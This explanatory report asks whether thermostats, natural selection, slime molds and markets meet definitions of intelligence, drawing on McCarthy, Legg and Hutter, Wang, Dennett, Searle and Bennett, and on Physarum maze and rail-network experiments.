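# Whether thermostats, evolution, slime molds and markets count as intelligent

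## What is the question, and which definitions raise it?

One common definition of intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. A thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees even when a door is open or the night is cold. A slime mold, a single-celled organism with no nervous system, can join two pieces of food by a short route through a maze. A market moves grain from regions with a surplus to regions with a shortage, although nobody plans the whole movement. Natural selection, the process by which heritable variants that leave more offspring become common, has produced eyes and wings. Each of the four seems to reach some end fairly reliably. Yet most people would hesitate to call a thermostat intelligent, and many would refuse.

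So either some of these systems are intelligent, or they only seem to fit the definition, or the definition is wrong. The other common definition of intelligence, the ability to adapt to an environment, has the same problem because plants, bacteria and whole species adapt too. An unwanted case is a system that fits a definition of intelligence even though most people would deny that it is intelligent. How serious a problem it is depends a good deal on the definition's exact wording.

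### Four wordings

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". "Achieve goals" covers the thermostat. "Computational part" excludes muscle, money and luck, so a crane's strength doesn't count as intelligence, but the phrase does little to exclude thermostats. A thermostat compares a reading with a set value to switch the heating on or off, and comparing two numbers is a tiny computation. McCarthy added that nobody can yet say in general which computational procedures we want to call intelligent, so "computational", the one word that might have excluded the thermostat, has no settled meaning. Anyone who thinks that markets or natural selection compute can apply the definition to them as well.

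In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for what ten definitions by psychologists had in common. They concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they also expressed this as a formula. An agent here is anything that receives signals from its surroundings and sends signals back, which includes a thermostat. Legg and Hutter don't list any mental abilities that an agent must have. They treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, but allow that capacities humans lack could equally produce it, so a slime mold's lack of a brain doesn't rule it out. The phrase "a wide range of environments" counts against a thermostat, which does one thing in one kind of place. But because the definition treats intelligence as a matter of degree, a narrow system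 has a small amount rather than none. Natural selection does less well than one might expect, because Legg and Hutter remark that solving a problem in the very long run may take little intelligence, since trying a vast number of solutions sometimes works.

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as the capacity of "an information-processing system to adapt to its environment" with "insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has finite powers, must respond in real time, and cannot restrict in advance which tasks it will face. The phrase "adapt to its environment" easily covers slime molds and, more loosely, markets. It also covers species under natural selection, since biologists use "adaptation" for what selection produces.

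Wang did not mean to include all of these. His commentary limits adaptation to changes that happen within a single system's lifetime and depend on its past experience, which excludes evolution. He also describes the opposite of intelligence as "having a constant and invariant ability", which fits an ordinary thermostat well. Neither limit appears in the sentence that people quote. Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence* gives a more restrictive definition that combines adaptation with goals. It defines intelligence as the "experience-driven form of adaptation" and, in the same sentence, as the ability of a system to achieve its goals with too little knowledge and too few resources.

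Psychologists had defined intelligence by adaptation long before. In the 1921 symposium *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, S. S. Colvin wrote that an individual is intelligent "in so far as he has learned, or can learn to adjust himself" to the environment. "Adjust" alone would cover a thermostat, but "learn" excludes an ordinary one, which responds to the thousandth cold night just as it did to the first. Whether a slime mold counts then depends on whether it learns, which is a matter for experiment. Colvin liked the definition because it "rightfully attributes intelligence" to animals that learn only by trial and error. Natural selection somewhat resembles trial and error spread over generations, although it would be odd to call a species an "individual", as the definition requires.

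Adaptation was a common choice. According to *Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence*, several contributors to the 1921 symposium appealed to it, and it was a major point of consensus at a later one. But these psychologists agreed that adaptation is the purpose of intelligence, which is a weaker claim than a definition. The purpose of a heart is to move blood, but a hospital pump that moves blood is not a heart. Someone who holds only that intelligence serves adaptation can consistently say that plants adapt by other means.

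### Intelligence, cognition, agency and consciousness

Intelligence is often confused with cognition, agency and consciousness. Cognition is the set of processes, such as perception, memory and reasoning, by which a system takes in, keeps and uses information. Intelligence, on the definitions above, concerns how well the system does with whatever processes it has. Agency is acting on one's surroundings to pursue ends that are in some sense one's own. At least in principle, intelligence could exist without agency. Legg and Hutter allow that something with no objective might be intelligent in the abstract, but they set the possibility aside because nobody could observe such intelligence. Consciousness is felt experience, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system.

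Not everyone separates these words in the same way. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Rapaport (2020) replaces "intelligence" with "cognition" as the subject of AI, and he lists consciousness among cognitive states and processes, alongside memory and planning. None of the four wordings mentions experience, and there is a good reason to leave it out. Wang points out, as do Legg and Hutter, that defining intelligence in terms of consciousness only replaces one word with another that is no easier to define. Whether a slime mold feels anything is a separate question from whether it is intelligent, and this report covers only the second.

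### Testing a definition by cases

Legg and Hutter test an old definition by applying it to a library. The psychologist V. A. C. Henmon had defined intelligence as the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge possessed. They reply that a library contains a great deal of knowledge, and ask whether it is intelligent. Some definitions include their own test case. *Artificial Intelligence Definitions* (2020), a one-page glossary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), defines intelligence as an ability to learn and to apply suitable techniques to problems and goals in a changing world. It then adds that a fully pre-programmed factory robot is accurate and consistent "but not intelligent", which shows that the requirement to learn should be read strictly.

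The argument has three premises that cannot all be true: whatever has a certain property is intelligent, this system has the property, and this system is not intelligent. How much this conflict damages a definition depends on the definition's purpose. Wang distinguishes a dictionary definition, which summarises how people use a word, from a working definition, which proposes a use for research. A clash with ordinary usage is an error in a dictionary definition, but in a working definition it is a drawback that other merits may outweigh. Wang takes his list of merits from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to existing use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. But he warns that too broad a definition becomes "vacant and trivial", and gives a computer program for sorting or arithmetic as an example of something most people would exclude.

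When a definition of intelligence seems to include an unwanted case, such as a thermostat, its defender can accept the case as intelligent, deny that the definition covers it, rate its intelligence as very low, or change the definition.

Anthony Trewavas, a plant biologist at the University of Edinburgh, defines intelligence as behaviour that varies adaptively during the lifetime of the individual. In *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)*, Trewavas (2026) applies this definition to a zebra that runs from a lion, a plant that grows far more root in dry soil, and an amoeba that eats a *Euglena* cyst (a dormant single-celled organism) but rejects a grain of sand of the same size. He accepts how much the definition includes, writing that "Life itself is intelligent". His position is consistent, but it loses a distinction, because people use the word "intelligent" to mark something that crows have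 and moss lacks, or has much less of. If moss is intelligent simply by being alive, people will need another word for that difference.

It is also hard to say where to stop accepting things as intelligent. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, changes shape as the oxygen pressure around it changes. In *Is cancer an intelligent species?*, Nicolazzo, Francescangeli and colleagues (2023) deny that this refined adjustment is a sign of intelligence. Yet they also argue that tumour cells in the bloodstream meet every criterion on a familiar list: adapting to change, reacting to the unexpected, solving problems and communicating. They avoid the difficulty by calling the cells' intelligence a metaphor. But if a cell can literally meet all these criteria without literally being intelligent, the criteria do not define intelligence.

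The answer also depends on how one measures success. Trewavas takes the dominance of plants on Earth as a good measure of their "intelligent capability". Legg and Hutter consider nearly the same inference, that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if the measure were survival or number of offspring, but they use it to illustrate how hard it is to validate a test of animal intelligence.

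A defender of a definition can deny that it covers a case such as the thermostat by reading one of its words strictly. The defender may say, for example, that the thermostat has no goal, because the goal is the householder's and the thermostat is part of how she reaches it. Wang makes a similar move when he explains that the adaptation he means takes place within one lifetime. The defender must then explain what the word means, and it would be circular to define a real goal as "the sort of goal that intelligent beings have". Wang can meet at least part of this demand, because an observer can check whether a system changes with experience. "Goal" is harder to define. Legg and Hutter describe it as an objective that the agent actively pursues, and a critic will want to know what "actively" adds.

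Treating intelligence as a matter of degree seems easy, and all four wordings leave some room for it (Colvin's "in so far as" already expresses degree). McCarthy denies that "Is this machine intelligent or not?" has a yes-or-no answer and is willing to call some programs "somewhat intelligent". The psychologist Robert Sternberg treats cockroaches similarly in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* (2019). Cockroaches have existed for roughly 300 million years, so as a species they have adapted very well, but he regards them as intelligent, if at all, in a more limited sense than the usual one. Trewavas cites Sternberg in support because Sternberg thinks that intelligence is adaptive, but the cockroach example suggests that their agreement is limited.

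Grading intelligence requires a scale, and few scales cover such different things. *A General Theory of Intelligence* proposes a relative one: if a system has *n* comparable systems and is more intelligent than *m* of them, its degree of intelligence is *m*/*n*. Wang concedes that this does not let us compare two arbitrary systems, which we would need to do to compare a thermostat with a market. A low grade also still attributes some intelligence to a thermostat, so it won't satisfy someone who thinks a thermostat has none.

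The remaining option is to amend the definition. Sternberg combines this with grading. He widens "adaptation" to include changing the environment to suit oneself and finding a new environment when necessary, and cockroaches have only a limited ability to do either. Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, amends Wang's definition in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (2020). He observes that sand "adapts" to the shape of a bucket and species adapt to their surroundings, but that neither is the kind of adaptation Wang's definition needs. He therefore puts "discretionarily constrained" in front of "adaptation", meaning that the agent or somebody else can impose arbitrary conditions on how the adapting proceeds, such as doing the dishes without breaking them or doing them before noon.

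The new words exclude the sand. It is less clear whether they exclude selection, because Thórisson lets somebody else set the constraint, and a pigeon breeder who keeps only the white birds seems to be setting one. (He could answer that breeding is no longer *natural* selection.) Amending a definition also makes it less simple, and simplicity is one of Carnap's four merits. Readers may also suspect that the author amended the definition to get the verdict he wanted, so a good amendment needs some reason besides the case it removes. Thórisson's reason is that the physical world is so full of novelty that no agent could store every response in advance, so an agent has to work out new courses of action under whatever constraints apply.

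Any of these repairs may stop a definition from being too broad but leave it too narrow, or the reverse. "Animal that flies" is a bad definition of a bird because it includes bats and excludes penguins. Colvin's definition similarly includes newer household thermostats that learn when people are at home, but excludes a spider's skill at building a web, which it never had to learn. Wang's sentence, without the commentary, covers plants and perhaps markets, but it may also give too little weight to being good at something. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) suggest that success at tasks should play a slightly larger part in it, partly to match the way people speak of animals and human experts. A surgeon who has performed one operation a thousand times has ample knowledge and time for it, so she doesn't face the shortage that Wang's definition requires. Wang can reply that the shortage concerns her whole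 situation rather than each task, so she is still intelligent. Even so, his account implies that her intelligence shows elsewhere than in the practised operation, and many of her patients would disagree.

Adding a condition to a definition can only exclude cases. A condition that excludes the thermostat doesn't help with the spider, and it may exclude other creatures that everybody wanted to keep. Rapaport doubts that a single sentence can define intelligence. He thinks some concepts are held together only by family resemblance, meaning that their members share overlapping likenesses but no one feature is common to all. One-sentence definitions of such concepts, in his view, suit dictionaries and quick overviews. He proposes a list of cognitive states and processes instead, but to apply it to slime molds, somebody must decide how many of the items are enough.

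## Does a thermostat have beliefs and goals?

Whether a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room warm, or only its owner does, depends on what a thermostat does and on what it takes to have a goal.

### Feedback control

Suppose a householder sets her thermostat to 20 °C, and it allows a margin of one degree each way. It then has three states. It turns the heating on at 19 °C or below, turns it off at 21 °C or above, and leaves it as it is in between.

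A thermostat might turn the heating on when the room cools to 19 °C and off when it warms to 21 °C. At 20 °C, the heating may be on or off, depending on which limit the room last reached. Without the gap between the limits, every small draught would flip the switch back and forth.

A thermostat works by feedback control, in which a system measures the gap between a variable and its set value and acts to reduce it. A timer that runs the boiler from six until eight also warms the house, but it does the same on a mild day as on a freezing one because it doesn't measure the room's temperature. The thermostat doesn't need to detect why the room is cold, because it responds to the temperature reading whether an open door or a hard frost lowered it.

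Philosophers often look for two marks of goal-directed behaviour. Persistence is getting back on course towards an outcome after a disturbance, and plasticity is reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different means. A thermostat has persistence, since it warms the room again after an open door has let in cold air. It has only a little plasticity, because it can bring the room to about 20 °C from 17 °C or 12 °C, but only by using the boiler, and it has no alternative if the boiler breaks.

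### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, a physiologist, an engineer and the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in a paper that some machines have purposes of their own. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of an attempt to build a device that would predict where an aircraft would be when an anti-aircraft shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that narrows the gap between the current state and an intended one.

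Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. By a goal they meant a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. They admitted this was vague but did not think it covered every machine. Engineers design a roulette wheel to have no purpose. A clock serves its maker's purpose, but its movement is not directed towards any final condition. They did, however, call machines such as target-seeking torpedoes "intrinsically purposeful". They would therefore have rejected the reply that the goal belongs only to the torpedo's owner, since the torpedo's own steering depends on where the target is.

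In a torpedo of this kind, the error controls the behaviour. Signals from the target restrain any movement that would overshoot it, which engineers call negative feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled in this way. They counted a frog's strike at a fly as purposeful but not teleological, because it is too fast for signals from the fly to correct it midway. They also noted that without damping, a machine that follows a moving light overshoots, corrects too hard, overshoots further the other way and finally misses. Similarly, when patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. This comparison led the three to suggest that the cerebellum mainly controls feedback in voluntary movement, so their classification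 gave them at least one hypothesis about the brain.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) counts behaviour as purposeful only if it is active, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy of its output. A wall thermostat only switches energy that comes from the boiler, which makes it more like a soaring bird, the paper's example of passive behaviour. The thermostat and boiler together do meet the requirement, so the purpose, if there is one, belongs to the heating system.

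Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, thought the definitions were far too broad. The three had defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) pointed out that a static object then "behaves" whenever the things around it move, so a milestone behaves when a cart goes past. He also objected that they had not defined "correlation". In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, which would include a boulder that rolls downhill and the wall that stops it.

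Requiring feedback excludes the boulder, because its distance from the wall does not steer it. But a dog can dig for a bone that somebody has already taken away, and it then has a purpose even though the missing bone can't send it a signal. Even the thermostat's signal comes from the room at its current 17 °C, not from the room at 20 °C, which doesn't exist yet. The setting on the dial guides the heating towards 20 °C.

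That suggests that a goal needs something inside the system to stand for the wanted state. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, argued in *Intentions*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, that a goal requires both persistence and some image or description, inside the system, of what it is to bring about. A thermostat's dial setting is such a description, though about the poorest possible. Minsky thought it futile to ask whether a machine that meets both conditions "really" wants anything, since he believed the distinction existed only in an observer's mind.

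In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that he seemed to object to almost everything in the 1943 paper. They asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if sensors and mechanical controls were steering instead of a driver. The difference matters little for predicting where the car will go next, but it matters a great deal for determining who wanted the man dead. The 1943 definition provides no way to separate these two questions.

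### McCarthy's three beliefs

McCarthy's definition of intelligence mentions only computation and goals, but a generation earlier he had claimed that even a simple thermostat can have beliefs (*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, 1979). He ascribed exactly three beliefs to the thermostat described above, one for each state: "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK". He also ascribed one goal to it, that the room should be OK. In his account, it has no other beliefs, not even about whether the heating is on, and it does not believe that it believes anything. He saw no need to credit it with understanding the concept "too cold", because those words belong to our language and not to the thermostat's.

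He offered criteria for judging a proposed set of beliefs, because he thought no direct definition of belief would work for every machine in every setting. A good set contains the obvious consequences of the beliefs in it. It is as consistent as possible, and it changes reasonably as new beliefs follow from old ones or come from observation. If some of the beliefs express goals, the machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve them. If the machine communicates, its assertions should be among its beliefs unless it has some reason to lie. Sometimes the set should include beliefs about what the machine does not know.

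McCarthy's last criterion is economy. When two ascriptions account equally well for a machine's behaviour and changes of state, he prefers the one with fewer beliefs. A stone doesn't change or do anything, so there is no need to ascribe any beliefs to it. The thermostat keeps its three beliefs, which are consistent, come from observation, and lead to action that suits its goal.

On this account, complexity alone is no reason to ascribe beliefs or goals to a machine. McCarthy remarked that cars are more complex than thermostats, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them. This is presumably because an ordinary car has no state that tracks its surroundings and no condition to which it returns. Cruise control, which holds a set speed uphill and down, would make a car about as good a candidate for beliefs and goals as a thermostat.

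McCarthy's method might allow several quite different sets of beliefs to be ascribed to the same system. He answered this worry by comparing the method to code-breaking. Nobody proves that the solution to a cryptogram is unique, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. The comparison is good, but it counts against his own example, because a thermostat does so little that, like a very short message, it can be interpreted in more than one way. He conceded that one could equally ascribe to it a belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and that it was not clear which ascription was better.

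He also gave a practical example from his own house. Thermostats upstairs and downstairs controlled the flow of hot water to each floor, and another made the furnace keep the water hot. One day it was too hot upstairs. One possible explanation was that the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, and another was that the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. The actual cause was that a controller had tried to turn off the flow but couldn't because a valve was stuck.

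Many people would naturally describe a faulty heating system in terms of believing, trying and failing, and this usefully separates a system that has the facts wrong from one that cannot act on them. But saying that either a sensor is wrong or a valve is stuck makes the same distinction, and it tells a plumber enough.

McCarthy acknowledged that ascribing beliefs to simple thermostats is "unnecessary for the study of thermostats", because anyone can understand how they work without it. He maintained that the ascription was still legitimate, partly to provoke people who regarded all such talk as sloppy, and partly because so simple a case shows clearly what an ascription involves. Ascribing beliefs becomes useful with systems that nobody can understand in detail. When a shared computer refuses to run somebody's program, a technician may ask whether the system believes that the user has just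 had a turn or that he has used up his quota. She can test those guesses while knowing very little about how the machine works inside.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett based a theory of belief on this kind of usefulness. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) begins with a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player can do this in three ways. From the physical stance, the player would work out the machine's physical state and apply the laws of nature, which would succeed in principle but take impossibly long. From the design stance, the player ignores what the machine is made of and assumes it will do what it was designed to do. People usually predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, though the prediction fails if the clock isn't working as designed. A chess program may be too complicated to predict from its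 design, so the player instead works out the best move, given the rules and the aim of winning, and expects the computer to make it. Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

Someone who adopts the intentional stance toward an object treats it as rational and works out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose. They then predict that it will do whatever furthers those wants in light of those beliefs.

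In 1971 Dennett described the choice of stance as pragmatic, neither right nor wrong in itself, and set aside the question of whether a computer "really" has beliefs. In *True Believers* (1981), he answered it by claiming that a believer is any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance, and that there is no further fact about belief to discover. The stance works on people, most mammals and thermostats, and to some extent on clams, which stay shut until they are "convinced" that a danger has passed. He excluded a lectern that "wants" to stay where it is, because the stance adds nothing to what we could already predict.

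Critics took this to mean that belief is in the eye of the beholder. Dennett denied it. People are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it works is a matter of fact. He imagined Martians clever enough to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords from physics alone. If they did not also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares, with the same effect on the market, they would have missed a pattern that is really there. (He developed the idea later in "Real Patterns".)

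The word "voluminously" matters here because the thermostat behaves very reliably, but the stance yields only a couple of predictions about it. Dennett called it as degenerate a case of an intentional system as could hold our attention for more than a moment. He thought that even attributing the three beliefs to it goes too far. The same mechanism, connected to a different sensor and a different output, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The device itself contributes only a belief that something is too F or too G, with F and G unspecified. Its state is about a particular boiler only because somebody has attached it to that boiler.

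Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat. He gave it an eye that can pick out people huddled and shivering, an ear so that somebody can tell it the room is cold, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably in a cold place if it is in Winnipeg in December. He let it choose the boiler fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. As the additions accumulate, the device can do fewer other jobs without a change to its insides, and nobody could now fit it to a train, for example. Its inner states, which could once have concerned almost anything, become hard to interpret as concerning anything except heat and this room. No single addition makes it a believer. Dennett thought that a thermostat and a person differ in degree, but so greatly that understanding one gives very little help with understanding the other.

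### Searle's objection

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, rejected such views. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), best known for its argument that running a program is not enough for understanding, he used McCarthy's thermostat as evidence against the research programme behind it. He argued that the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't, so this fact is a counterexample to any theory that denies it. Real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and he asked what it would take for a lump of metal on the wall to have any of those. He also argued that the difference between what has a mind and what doesn't must lie in the things themselves, because otherwise anybody could decide to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as minds. He thought that when we say a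 thermostat perceives a change in temperature, we are only extending our own purposes to our tools.

McCarthy wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, and he refused in advance to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities". He could say that a thermostat lacks anxiety, and so lacks anxious beliefs, but still has calm ones. That answers the list of adjectives but hardly the suspicion behind it. By McCarthy's own account, the thermostat does no reasoning, so its three beliefs never combine to produce a fourth. Beliefs that cannot produce new ones lack much of what makes beliefs worth ascribing.

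Dennett has a better answer to the hurricane example. People can treat a hurricane as though it wanted to reach Florida, but they will soon predict badly because of how hurricanes behave.

Dennett also had an answer to the point about tools. A thermostat gets its purpose from the people who made and installed it, but he held that we get ours from natural selection in much the same way. If a borrowed purpose disqualifies the thermostat, it may disqualify us too. Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher broadly on Dennett's side, was unconvinced. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) pointed out that people were explaining one another by beliefs and desires for centuries before anyone thought of evolution. In his view, such explanations depend on how a creature behaves, and would behave, in various surroundings, whatever made it that way. If he is right, the thermostat's origin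 in a factory has no bearing on whether it has beliefs and goals.

Searle's strongest evidence is still the conviction that thermostats don't have beliefs. McCarthy could answer that whether they do is the point in dispute. But most people share the conviction, and a theory that explained it would be better than one that required them to give it up.

### Bennett's unity condition

In principle, a chemical or mechanical account can explain every movement an animal makes, and do so more deeply and precisely than talk of beliefs can. Bennett therefore asked what justifies using the less precise account. Not knowing the chemistry would justify it only until someone worked the chemistry out. He answered that talk of beliefs is legitimate only when it brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common, a requirement he called the unity condition.

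Suppose a sea creature's only behavior is to wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it meets a trace of a certain chemical. The link between that stimulus and that movement accounts for everything it does, so a desire for food would explain nothing more. Another animal runs after food, swims to it, climbs for it and kills for it, prompted sometimes by a smell and sometimes by a sound. Its movements share no muscular pattern, and no single stimulus prompts them all. The common factor is that each time, the animal could do something that would bring it food, and did it. An observer who understands this can predict that the animal will dig when the food is underground, even if she has never seen it dig.

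She is entitled to the prediction only if something ties the episodes together, since otherwise the pattern might be a coincidence. Bennett named two things that could. Evolution may have kept a whole collection of mechanisms because they got food for the animal's ancestors, or the animal may have learned which movements bring food. (Fred Dretske, another philosopher, relied on learning alone.)

The condition must also allow for mistakes, because a belief that could never be false would explain nothing. Bennett imagined an animal that snaps up flies and sometimes a windblown piece of bark of the same size. The animal might mistake the bark for a fly, or it might correctly believe that it is catching something small and dark. Bennett chose between these interpretations by looking at the rest of its behaviour. If it has other ways of catching flies and ignores every other chance to eat bark,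 then it is after flies, and it caught the bark by mistake.

A thermostat meets none of these criteria. It turns the heating on whenever the sensor reads 19 °C or less and off whenever it reads 21 °C or more, and these two rules describe everything it does. It is also unclear whether a thermostat can make a mistake. If somebody puts a lamp under the sensor, the reading rises to 21 °C while the room stays at 17 °C. Perhaps the thermostat now falsely believes that the room is too hot, or perhaps it correctly believes that the air by the sensor is. It doesn't interact with the room in any other way that could show which belief it has.

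McCarthy observed that thermostats measure and represent temperature by various mechanisms, yet the same three beliefs fit them all. This seems to favor ascribing beliefs to them, because the ascription unifies different devices. Bennett's condition, however, concerns different episodes in one device's operation. A description from Dennett's design stance, which mentions temperatures and set values but not beliefs, also groups the devices just as well.

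Dennett's improved thermostat would do much better. Shivering occupants, a spoken complaint and knowledge of Canadian winters all bear on whether the room will be warm, though they have no physical stimulus in common. Buying fuel and checking the weather stripping also bear on this, though they involve different movements. Dennett and Bennett therefore largely agree about which additions matter, but they disagree about the bottom of the scale. Dennett counted the simple thermostat as a believer of a very poor sort. Bennett accepted that the justification for talking about beliefs comes in degrees, but noted that some things can still have none at all, much as a single grain of sand isn't a very small heap. Bennett's view seems better because it accounts for the ordinary conviction that a simple thermostat has no beliefs, without denying that the improvement is gradual.

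He did think that a thermostat's behaviour fits the basic form of goal-directed explanation, in which a thing does A because it wants G and thinks that A will bring G about. He thought an ordinary vending machine's behaviour doesn't fit, because nothing the machine does gets coins into it. So it is fair to credit the thermostat with an as-if goal, one that people can ascribe because the behaviour fits it, whether or not anything in the system represents it. The thermostat's dial setting arguably does represent its goal, though whether a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates is a larger question.

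### Having a goal and being intelligent

The reply that the thermostat has no goal is weaker than it looked. The householder chooses the temperature, but the heating system restores it, and the loosest usable sense of "goal" requires only that. Anyone who wants a stricter sense can adopt Bennett's condition, but must then apply it to every slime mold and market too.

Even if a thermostat had a goal in the strict sense, it would not follow that it was intelligent. McCarthy thought that most machines that can solve problems have beliefs, but this does not imply that everything with beliefs can solve problems. Rosenblueth and colleagues also distinguished purposeful behaviours by how much anticipation they require. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to, a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, and a person throwing a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both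 the target and the stone. All three behaviours are purposeful on the 1943 definition, but Rosenblueth and colleagues suspected that the ability to anticipate more was one of the things that set humans apart from other mammals.

Doing better at a goal does not always take more intelligence. A thermostat that keeps a room within a tenth of a degree of its setting does better than one that keeps it within a full degree, but nobody would call it more intelligent.

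When the valve stuck in McCarthy's house, the family turned the whole heating system off while they waited for the replacement part, let the house cool down, and then let both floors warm up together. McCarthy remarked that the controls were physically capable of doing the same. The controls had the goal and the switches, but only the family worked out another method when the usual one failed.

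## What does a slime mold do when it solves a maze?

A slime mold in a maze appears more resourceful than a thermostat because it can end up connected to its food by a short route even when many corridors are dead ends. Most of the experiments use one species, *Physarum polycephalum*.

### One cell and its tubes

In its feeding stage, *Physarum* is a single cell with millions of nuclei. It can grow to 900 square centimetres, nearly one and a half sheets of A4 paper, and it crawls at up to 5 centimetres an hour in search of bacteria and yeasts. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023), a review of research on the species, reports that a piece cut from the cell organises itself into a complete slime mold within minutes.

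The front edge of the cell spreads out like a fan, and behind it the cell forms a network of gel-walled tubes filled with fluid. According to *The role of noise in self-organized decision making*, the gel contracts about every two minutes, which pushes the fluid back and forth, carrying nutrients and chemical signals. The cell can rearrange the network within a few hours. Food makes the nearest part of the cell pulse faster and soften, so fluid flows towards it, while light and certain salts have the opposite effect. Each small region responds to its own surroundings and to the pulsing of its neighbours, and no region directs the rest.

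### The maze

Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth (2000), in *Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism*, reported that a slime mold, a single cell, can find the shortest path between two points in a maze. The slime mold already filled every corridor when the researchers supplied food at two places, so it did not have to feel its way from an entrance to an exit. It then withdrew from the rest of the maze until a single tube connected the food sources. Their follow-up paper, *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001), reports that the parts in dead ends shrink first, and then only the shortest of the remaining connections survives.

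The maze had only four complete routes, and the cell occupied all of them from the start, so it had to prune routes more than search for them. This made the task easier than it would be for a person, who can only be in one corridor at a time.

Nakagaki and his colleagues concluded that cellular material can show "a primitive intelligence". On the day the paper appeared, NPR's *slime mould smarts* (2000) reported that slime-mould experts found the result "far from remarkable".

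Some later mazes were easier still. In one that Reid describes, food sat at the centre of a circular labyrinth whose walls cut through the agar (the jelly the slime mold crawls on). Chemicals from the food could spread only along the corridors, so a slime mold that moved towards the stronger scent would follow the shortest path. Following the scent takes chemical sensing and movement, but no choice between known routes.

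### The Tokyo rail network

In *Rules for Biologically Inspired Adaptive Network Design*, Tero, Takagi and colleagues (2010) tested how *Physarum* handles a trade-off similar to the one rail planners face between short journeys, the cost of track and the risk of a broken link. They placed 36 food sources in the positions of cities around Tokyo, in a 17-centimetre-wide arena shaped like the coastline, and put a small slime mold at Tokyo. It spread over most of the land, then thinned out, and after about a day a network of tubes connected the food. In some trials the researchers shone light on the areas that correspond to mountains and lakes, because the cell avoids bright light.

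The researchers divided each network's total length by that of the minimal network, the shortest one that could connect all the cities. The ratio was about 1.8 for the real railway and averaged 1.75 across 21 slime mold networks, with a standard deviation or error of 0.30, so some slime molds built considerably more tube than others. To measure efficiency, the researchers divided the average distance between pairs of cities along each network by the same average for the minimal network. The railway and the slime molds both scored 0.85, which means that journeys were about 15 per cent shorter than on the minimal network.

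The railway tolerated faults better than the slime molds' networks did. A single failed link had a 4 per cent chance of cutting off part of the railway, compared with 14 per cent for the slime molds grown under the pattern of light and 20 per cent for those grown without it. Tero, Takagi and colleagues call the railway's advantage marginal, but a failure was between three and five times as likely to split the slime molds' networks.

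The slime mold built networks with about the same total length and efficiency as Tokyo's railway, but they were less robust. The researchers, not the slime mold, decided where the cities should go when they placed the food. The resemblance to the railway doesn't show that either network is the best possible one.

### How the tubes select a route

Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki (2007), in *A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding*, based a model on one observation, that tubes with a strong flow thicken while tubes with a weak flow shrink. They treated the filled maze as a network of tubes that meet at junctions. Fluid enters at one food source and leaves at the other at a constant rate. The flow *Q* through each tube is

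*Q* = *D* × (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / *L*

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the pressures at its two ends, *L* is its length, and *D* is its conductivity, a measure of how easily fluid passes. Conductivity rises with the fourth power of the radius, so a tube twice as wide has sixteen times the conductivity. As much fluid leaves each junction as enters it, which is enough to fix every flow in the network. Each tube then grows or shrinks at the rate

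d*D*/d*t* = *f*(|*Q*|) − *D*

The function *f* increases with flow, and the term −*D* makes a tube wither when nothing passes through it. The new conductivities change the flows, which then change the conductivities again, and so on.

A dead end has no outlet, so it carries no flow and withers whatever happens in the other tubes. The researchers saw the same in a real slime mold they had shaped like a T. When they put food at two of its three ends, the branch to the third soon disappeared.

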